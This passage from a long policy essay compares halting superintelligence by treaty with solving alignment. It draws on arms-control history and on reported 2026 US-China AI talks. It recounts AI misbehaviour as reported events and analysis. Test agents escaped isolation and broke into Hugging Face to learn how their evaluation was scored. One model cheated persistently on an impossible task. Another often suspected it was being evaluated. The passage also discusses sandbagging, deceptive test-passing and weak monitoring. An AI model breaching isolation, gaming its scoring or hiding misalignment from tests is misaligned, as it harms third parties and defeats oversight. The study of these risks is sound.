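Governments also need a way to settle disagreements before they use the switch. A critic of the AI Futures Project argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A has no such procedure. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic points out that countries normally sign agreements to settle disputes without threats.

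A Plan A co-author replies that the team debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and thinks that open research and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even without one. The critic answers that countries would be less willing to sign without a procedure. The danger from AI is uncertain, but a rival would definitely have the power to wreck their economy, and might use it for other reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might also be less clear than a radar warning of incoming missiles, since it might come from a panel of experts who disagreed.

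Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests. They would be hosting targets for a foreign attack, and would presumably want a say in the rules and something in return.

These objections seem strongest against an agreement that allows powerful AI up to a ceiling, because governments would have to keep deciding what was safe. A halt with a fixed limit on compute would give them less to argue about until someone wanted to change the limit.

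### Monitoring or locks on chips

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that use AI chips with a built-in security processor. Under a *verification-based* agreement, the chips report how they have been used, and governments respond if someone breaks the rules. Under a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and nobody can change the rules without the consent of all or most members. The second kind might seem safer because it aims to make cheating impossible rather than relying on a threat.

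Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one that locks the rules into the chips. If one country cheats on a verification-based agreement and the others find out, they can abandon the rules at once and use their own chips freely, so the cheater gains only a small lead. If the rules are locked into the chips and one country secretly learns to break the locks, its rivals remain bound while it gets ahead.

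In their model, an agreement is stable if

$$W(1-d)p < 1,$$

where $W$ is the value of winning a race compared with keeping the agreement, $d$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $p$ is the chance that the first country to cheat wins. If $W$ is 1.5 and $d$ is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as $p$ is below 74%. Suppose quick detection keeps $p$ at 55%. Cheating is then worth 0.74, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If a country that breaks the locks has an 85% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.15. These two values of $p$ are only illustrations, but they show how a stronger barrier could make cheating more tempting for the one country that got through it.

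The model treats losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie note that most states would rather lose, which makes cheating somewhat more attractive than in the model. They also give two reasons to prefer locks in some cases. When a verification-based agreement breaks down, every country has large numbers of unrestricted chips and may rush to use them. And if a few hours of cheating could give a decisive advantage, the others would have no time to respond. In 2025 they did not find this second scenario particularly plausible. Judging by Forethought's figure of 14 hours, it could become so under Plan A, where the supply of chips grows enormously before the deal fails. Their argument for monitoring is therefore strongest when countries have few chips and breakout takes months.

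### Defending against what a defector builds

The fourth answer to the objection is to prepare in case nobody stops the defector. Bengio and colleagues would use their non-agentic Scientist AI as a *guardrail*. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. Because the Scientist AI has no goals, it should not help the agent deceive people.

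A guardrail would have to be very reliable. If it caught 99% of dangerous actions and an agent attempted 50 of them, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one got through, assuming the errors were independent. An agent that could predict the guardrail's errors would be more likely to succeed. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues is a research plan and reports no trial of such a guardrail on a highly capable agent.

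A guardrail can't control a defector who refuses to install it, but it could still protect people indirectly. If cloud companies and developers put guardrails on the agents they run for customers, a defector would find it harder to use those agents to cause harm. A laboratory that makes DNA to order could use Scientist AI to recognise a request for part of a dangerous virus. Defenders could also use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, or to suggest vaccines.

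These defences help most against a defector with limited means, such as a criminal group running agents made from open-weight models. A hospital that repairs its software and can keep working when its network fails is safer against any attacker. Defence is much less certain against a state with superintelligence, or against a superintelligence that has escaped its makers, because either might attack in ways nobody had prepared for. Even a known threat, such as an engineered virus, can spread faster than defenders can respond.

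A non-agentic defender also faces the problem Gwern describes for trading firms. If a person has to approve each response to a cyberattack, an autonomous attacker can act many times before the defender responds once. Defenders could let narrow agents respond automatically within a single network, which Bengio and colleagues might allow. Against a much more capable attacker, defenders might need a safe superintelligent agent, which would require solving the alignment problem.

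## What past agreements and current diplomacy show

Governments have tried to ban or limit dangerous technologies before, and in most cases somebody broke or left the agreement. Four cases are similar enough to AI to be useful, though they differ in how many actors could defect, what a defector stood to gain, whether others could detect a defection, and how much harm one violation did.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

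The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins for anything but peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention at once and then greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior insider to reach the West, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's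 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects staff to expose a secret AI project. Suppose 3,000 people understood what the Soviet programme was for, and the first of them to tell the West did so after 15 years. That is one disclosure in 45,000 person-years. At that rate, an AI project known to 300 people would have about a 3% chance of being exposed within five years. If each person instead had a 0.2% chance of disclosing it each year, the chance of exposure would be 95%. The figure of 3,000 is a guess, and the Soviet Union controlled travel more tightly than most countries do now, but a police state can clearly keep a very large secret for a long time.

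The convention defines the offence by its purpose because the same equipment can grow germs for a weapon or for a vaccine. A ban on AI agents would face a similar problem, since the same model can answer questions or, with a scaffold, act on its own. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. There were no inspections that could have shown him otherwise.

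The US gave up its germ weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because such weapons are unreliable in battle and nobody can sell them openly. Giving up superintelligence would be a much bigger sacrifice, so more countries might want to break an agreement to halt training. But a halt should be easier to check than the convention, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while a germ-weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building.

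### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to build any, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today nine countries have it.

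Four countries have built their first nuclear weapon since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa built six bombs before joining, then dismantled them. North Korea joined, cheated and left. Iraq also cheated, by running a secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

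Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in 2004 that by some estimates 40 countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. If 40 countries had been able to make them throughout, four new nuclear states in 56 years would mean that each country had about a 0.18% chance per year of becoming one. If ten actors could build superintelligence and each had the same yearly chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection in ten years would be about 16%. The nuclear record is excellent by the standards of arms control, but a similar record might not be good enough if a single defector could cause a global catastrophe.

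North Korea also shows that finding a defector early is not enough. In 1992 inspectors noticed that its plutonium samples did not match its declaration. Other governments then had 14 years before its first nuclear test in 2006. They tried talks, aid and sanctions, and the US considered an airstrike in 1994. If they had instead needed to stop an eight-month training run, it would have finished before the first round of talks ended.

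The inspectors had an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because the amount of material needed for a bomb hardly changes. The agency puts it at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous AI system keeps falling. The harm from a new nuclear state is usually a *risk* of war, since a country can own a bomb for decades without using it, but a superintelligence that escaped control would do damage whether or not its owner wanted it to.

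### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do this until scientists resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also forbade it, but carried no serious penalty. Several American scientists had heard about He's plans, but none alerted the public.

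Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that babies had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth, which suggests that punishment and disgrace can restore a norm after someone breaks it. But in 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised about 30 million US dollars to study embryo editing, so the norm may be harder to keep once investors see a market.

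He Jiankui needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic, which makes his case more like someone turning a downloaded model into an agent than like a state training superintelligence. He also revealed the violation himself because he wanted fame, whereas a company or government hoping to profit from a forbidden agent would keep it secret. The biggest difference is in the scale of harm. His violation put three children at risk, and the world had time to react before anyone copied him. If the first forbidden agent causes a catastrophe, punishing whoever built it will come too late.

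### New START

New START, signed by the US and Russia in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it. The two countries completed 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

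Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Verification had worked, and the US had not accused Russia of exceeding the limits by much. The treaty failed because the wider relationship between the two governments broke down. Its inspections ran for nine years, slightly less than the delay in Plan A.

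New START involved only two countries, both with decades of practice. It limited missiles that were large and hard to replace quickly, and that neither country could sell. When the treaty lapsed, each side still had enough weapons to deter the other, so a few hundred extra warheads would not have made much difference. A country that left an AI agreement could put its chips to forbidden use within days, unless it had already given them up under the agreement, as MIRI's draft would require.

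| | Capable actors | Military and commercial value | Visibility | Harm from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Dozens of states, some small groups | Limited military, no legal market | Low | From a few deaths to a pandemic |
| Nuclear weapons | About 40 states | Very high military, no legal market | High for reactors, lower for enrichment | A higher risk of war; millions of deaths if used |
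| Gene-edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | No military, perhaps some commercial | Low until someone talks | A few children |
| Missiles under New START | 2 states | Very high military, no legal market | High | Small, if a few extra warheads |
| Agents made from public models | Anyone with a decent computer | Moderate military, high commercial | Very low | Usually limited by the model's ability |
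| Superintelligence | A few companies and states, but growing | Very high in both | High for big data centres, low for research | Possibly everyone |

Superintelligence has the worst combination of value and harm in the table. The main advantages for a ban on it are that few actors are involved and their data centres are visible, but both advantages will shrink as algorithms improve. A ban on all agents would lack both from the start.

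### What the US and China agreed in September

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the US had issued no similar statement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides held their first dialogue on AI as part of the same round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

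President Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), covers AI in the seventh of its eight points. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", to hold the next exchange in November, and to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

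The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has nearly the same wording but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the usual sense. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The term does not appear in the Chinese text. Berkowitz adds that nobody has made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

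A verified limit on AI would need a rule both countries define the same way, declarations of their chips and training runs, inspectors to check the declarations, and an agreed response to a violation. The September texts contain none of these. Bessent's proposal also left out export controls on chips.

The channel could still prevent an unwanted war. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, American officials could explain that it was an accident. The US and China set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and a hotline on cybercrime in 2016, but War on the Rocks finds that such links have generally not worked as the US expected when tensions rose. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

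### What the November meetings produced

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

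Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in slightly different ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two might not.

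China's published account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. The evidence for the military understanding is therefore an American minister's description of it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

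In a narrower precedent, Xi and President Biden both affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends this to conventional war and is the closest the two governments have come to a joint limit on AI agents. But it restricts only how their armed forces use agents and leaves companies free to build them. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector could not easily tell whether an officer had considered an attack or had approved the system's recommendation in one second. Gwern's argument about speed suggests that armies would be tempted to approve attacks without considering them.

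Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply.

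Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Bills, public statements and polls

The strongest proposal in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the list of traits is too broad. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

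American courts could enforce a law of this kind, and it would go further than anything the two presidents have discussed. But it would not bind China, so by MIRI's estimate it would gain little time on its own.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The coalition is unusually broad, but the statement sets no threshold and proposes no inspections, and few of the people who would have to stop work have signed it.

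Polls suggest that many Americans would agree with it. The institute's poll of 2,000 US adults, published with the statement, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. An organisation campaigning for a ban may choose questions that favour one, but other polling has produced similar results. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025) found that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. However, people who support safety rules may not support a halt, and neither poll asked them to weigh a halt against the possibility that China would carry on.

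### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but cannot make rules, and it does not cover military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The US and China therefore disagree even about where to negotiate a worldwide agreement.

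The UN has discussed autonomous weapons longer than any other kind of AI agent. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for further work towards rules on them, with the US and Russia among the five against. More than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never be used for or allowed to do. Less than a month before that deadline, no such agreement is close.

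The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI's risks in September 2026. The Council could impose sanctions on a country that endangered the world with AI, but the US and China can each veto them. The UN might help bring smaller countries into an agreement between those two, but it could not force either of them to make one.

### Whether clearer risks would bring agreement

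Bengio expects governments to agree to limits once the danger is harder to deny, and scholars in China have made related arguments. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI between the United States and China "promising". Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy worries that rivalry could overshadow the dialogue, but thinks the escape of OpenAI agents during a test has made communication more vital. Godek and Elmgren have more modest hopes. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they point to the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea, and argue that such talks can last if they stay narrow and both sides find them useful.

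The Cold War gives this view some support. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until May 1972, nearly nine years after the hotline. The same delay starting in September 2026 would last until 2035, and Plan A says superintelligence could arrive around 2030 without a deal.

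Others doubt that a shared danger will be enough. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that "aggressive action together" is very difficult because they value AI as a way to compete. China-US Focus argued about earlier talks that a formal treaty was unlikely soon and that parallel promises would be hard to verify or enforce.

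The sceptics have the better explanation of 2026 so far. AI became visibly more dangerous and developers themselves asked for a slower pace, but the two governments responded with a dialogue and an incident channel, not with limits. An AI system that can break into computers is frightening, but it is also a weapon that each side wants to have first. In the month the US agreed to the dialogue, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Similarly, the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up germ weapons. The optimists' best reply is that a few months is too short a test, since the dialogue began only in September and neither country has yet suffered a disaster.

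Even leaders who wanted a limit would need officials able to negotiate one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that have a role in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for negotiating with China about their risks. It describes a similar problem in China. The US created a dedicated arms control agency in 1961, eight years before its first formal talks with the Soviet Union on limiting long-range missiles.

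## Whether coordination is easier than solving alignment

The US and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of incidents, which falls far short of agreeing to a halt. Alignment is also unsolved, so this limited progress doesn't by itself show that coordination is harder.

### What each task demands

| | Halting superintelligence | Aligning superintelligent agents |
|---|---|---|
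| What counts as success | Nobody builds them | They reliably do what their developers or users intend, even when they could get away with something else |
| Whether people can recognise success | Partly, because chips and buildings leave traces but research leaves few | Poorly, because a safe agent and a deceptive one can behave alike in tests |
| Who has to succeed | Every capable actor | Every actor that builds, unless the first can protect people from the rest |
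| How long success must last | Until somebody solves alignment, or for ever | Through every new generation of systems |
| Whether people can correct a failure | Often, if they find the project before it finishes | Perhaps not, once the system can outwit them |

A treaty has to survive every election, war and trade dispute. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. An alignment method does not collapse in this way, but it may stop working on more capable systems. Developers plan to have each generation of AI help build the next. Kokotajlo objected in a Lawfare interview that this relies on a chain of trust whose first link is already faulty, because today's models are not aligned. Even if today's models were aligned and each of ten generations had a 95% chance of passing on the right goals, the chance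 that all ten did so would be only 60%.

Governments can learn from a treaty's failures. After Iraq deceived nuclear inspectors, for example, governments gave the inspectors wider access. Developers learn from alignment failures too, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some may stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. A treaty can also fail beyond repair if a hidden project succeeds before anyone finds it.

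The two tasks tend to be hard in the same circumstances. Kokotajlo points out that if a hidden project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months. Such rapid progress would make a treaty hard to enforce, but it would also leave very little time for alignment without one. Someone who rejects coordination because a small group could build superintelligence in a basement should be even more worried about the large companies.

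### Alignment has a defection problem too

Even a reliable alignment method would not protect people if one capable developer skipped it to save time. This problem is smaller if safe agents are worth almost as much as unsafe ones. In an earlier example, agents were worth 100 to a country and non-agentic AI was worth 80, so a country that kept to a ban on agents gave up 20. If safe agents were worth 95, using them instead of unsafe ones would mean giving up only 5. A country that expected to bear 10 units of harm from its own unsafe agents would break the ban but adopt the safe agents.

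Nobody knows how large the difference will be. Kokotajlo calls the extra cost a "safety tax" and compares it to the price of seat belts and airbags. He gives the example of a method that works well but needs ten times as much compute. A developer using that method would fall 2.1 years behind if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 1.3 years if they improved sixfold, according to the formula for catching up with a frozen frontier. With a method that needed only 10% more compute, the developer would fall about a month behind at the slower rate.

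American companies lead China by about six months. With threefold yearly progress, that lead would let them use a safety method that needs 1.7 times the compute without falling behind. With sixfold progress, they could use one that needs about 2.4 times. If safety required more compute than that, a careful developer would fall behind unless its rivals agreed to accept the same overhead. Developers would then need much the same coordination that alignment was supposed to make unnecessary.

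A country gives up less by aligning its agents than by forgoing them, but alignment is harder to verify. Inspectors can count a rival's chips. To check that its agents are aligned, they would need access to the models and a test that a deceptive agent could not pass, and nobody has such a test. People who download an open-weight model can also train away its safeguards, whatever precautions the original developer took.

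Even if everyone used aligned agents, some dangers would remain. An aligned agent does what its owner wants, and its owner might want to seize power. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and war, so people who are not worried about misalignment could still support it. But it would delay the benefits of superintelligence too.

### The state of alignment in late 2026

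In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

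The agents broke into another company to pursue something close to the goal of their test, and do not seem to have been plotting against humanity. This fits Bengio and colleagues' argument that a slightly wrong goal can lead a capable agent to seek access it should not have. The incident also shows that a leading developer could not keep its own agents isolated. Plan A would rely on much stricter isolation, and would have AIs from different companies watch each other. The Hugging Face agents all came from one developer, so we cannot infer from the incident whether agents from rival companies would cooperate as readily.

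In a smaller incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, mistakenly gave a model an impossible task. AISI reports that the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

Anthropic's view of its models has become slightly less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

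METR examined that rating in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

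METR had made a similar criticism in the spring. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The October finding matters more for the comparison with coordination. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as developers improve them, unless alignment improves too.

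AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It does not show that Mythos was hiding anything, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would.

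Suppose a misaligned model behaved well whenever it detected a test and revealed its misalignment otherwise. If it detected 96% of tests, each test would have a 4% chance of exposing it. A developer that was 40% sure its model was aligned would be only 41% sure after the model passed one test. By comparison, a clean inspection in the stag-hunt example raised a country's confidence in its rival from 40% to 63%.

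Developers run many tests, and a hundred independent ones would have a 98% chance of catching this model. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, and it might wait to misbehave until it had something to gain. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, points out that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The 2026 incidents show that people can still investigate such incidents, at least when the harm is small and the agents leave a record.

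### What each side expects

Scher and colleagues do not think alignment is on track to be solved before someone builds superintelligence. Training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so developers cannot simply edit a model to give it a particular goal. Developers also fail at problems that should be far easier, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping models from lying and gaming their tests. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

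In 2025 they believed that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect immediately, though they warned that further progress in AI could weaken it. They also said the political will did not yet exist. They give no probability that alignment will fail, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

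This is a good argument that a halt requires fewer scientific discoveries than alignment does. It is a weaker argument that a halt is easier overall, because a treaty mainly needs political will. Friedman explains why a shared danger may not produce that will. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can check whether each side is keeping its promises, but the two governments would still have to agree on how much power each should have.

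Carlsmith thinks people dismiss international restraint too quickly, because political opinion could change drastically as AI transforms the world. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The example shows that countries can make enormous sacrifices. It is weaker evidence that they would do so jointly with their main rival, although the Soviet Union and the Western Allies did fight on the same side.

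Even so, Carlsmith expects a halt to last years at best, because algorithms are hard to police. He regards avoiding superintelligent agents as a "waystation" to a full solution. He thinks never building them would be a serious mistake, and that people could not keep to that decision anyway. He therefore rejects the idea that people concerned about safety should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. That would make sense, he says, for someone highly confident that only a ban lasting decades could save humanity, but he does not think anyone should be that confident.

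Yudkowsky and Soares would use a long halt to enhance human intelligence, then have the enhanced people solve alignment. Carlsmith replies that biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. Copying human brains into computers might be faster in the end, but by one estimate fewer than 500 people work directly on it. The plan therefore needs a long halt, which Carlsmith thinks is the hardest kind to sustain.

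Plan A would use a deal to gain time for alignment. Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment if they carried out the plan really well, but he does not expect them to solve it in time. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control unless they change course. In August 2026, Lawfare's host reported that Kokotajlo had changed two estimates after the Hugging Face incident. He had raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%, near the top of his team's range of 5–20%, and lowered the chance that the US would simply race ahead from 30% to 20%.

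These odds can be used to compare the value of work on coordination and on alignment. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% without a deal (a figure chosen only to illustrate "more likely than not") and, as Kokotajlo estimates, 15% with one. If the chance of a deal is 18%, the overall risk is about 52%. Raising the chance of a deal to 28% would reduce the overall risk to about 47%. Alignment research would achieve the same reduction if it lowered the risk without a deal from 60% to about 54.5%. The example supports Carlsmith's point that a low chance of success is not in itself a reason to give up on coordination. The value of additional work depends on how much it can improve the odds.

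There may be little time for either coordination or solving alignment. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for AI to take over AI research was the end of 2028. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the Plan A scenario, the US does not choose its policy until 2029.

Anthropic's case for solving alignment while building starts from its claim that a developer that paused alone would lose the ability to do safety research. The most capable models have faults that weaker ones lack, and a company that makes them can study those faults and try out remedies. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on the benefits of operating at the frontier, according to the table of contents in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi. The commentary also lists lapses that the report discusses,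 including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

The events of 2026 partly support this argument because they exposed serious faults while the damage was still small. Anthropic also disclosed lapses and showed METR evidence that Anthropic kept from the public. But learning from mistakes works only if small failures come first and people recognise them. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic would detect a higher risk are therefore a serious problem for Anthropic's strategy. The "low" rating also applies only to the models Anthropic had in July 2026, not to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

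### Whether AI can help more with alignment than with diplomacy

Carlsmith expects AI to speed up alignment research more than diplomacy, because developers can run many copies of an AI researcher, while a treaty depends on the interests and decisions of particular people, such as the president of the United States.

The formula for Gwern's trading firm gives a rough idea of how much more AI could speed up alignment research than negotiation. If people had to do a tenth of the work in alignment research, such as deciding which results to trust, AI could make the research at most ten times as fast, so ten years of work would take at least one year. If people had to do half the work of a negotiation, AI could at most double its speed. Both shares are guesses, and experiments that take a long time to run would reduce the speedup in research.

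Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, who would together do 100 billion researcher-years of work in a year. But people would first have to trust them. An AI with the wrong goals might do poor work on purpose, or design a successor that shared its goals. Astral Codex Ten calls this a bootstrapping problem. Under Plan A, the first expert-level AIs would work in guarded data centres while other AIs and people checked what they did. They would start by making themselves or their successors more trustworthy, and people would rely on them for the hardest parts of alignment only after that. The hope is to eventually have a more mathematical kind of AI whose safety researchers can prove.

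AI that can do alignment research can also make AI more capable. In a race, each company has a strong reason to use most of these AIs for capability research, which shortens the time available for alignment even as AI speeds up alignment research. A government could change this without a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that it could require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

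AI could help with coordination less directly, by designing better equipment for inspectors or forecasting the results of a race. Astral Codex Ten describes a hope that politicians and voters will come to trust AI forecasters with a good record. But a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American AI that recommended a treaty, unless China could check for itself that the AI had no hidden loyalties. So the most ambitious uses of AI in diplomacy depend on progress in alignment.

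### If either task is only half done

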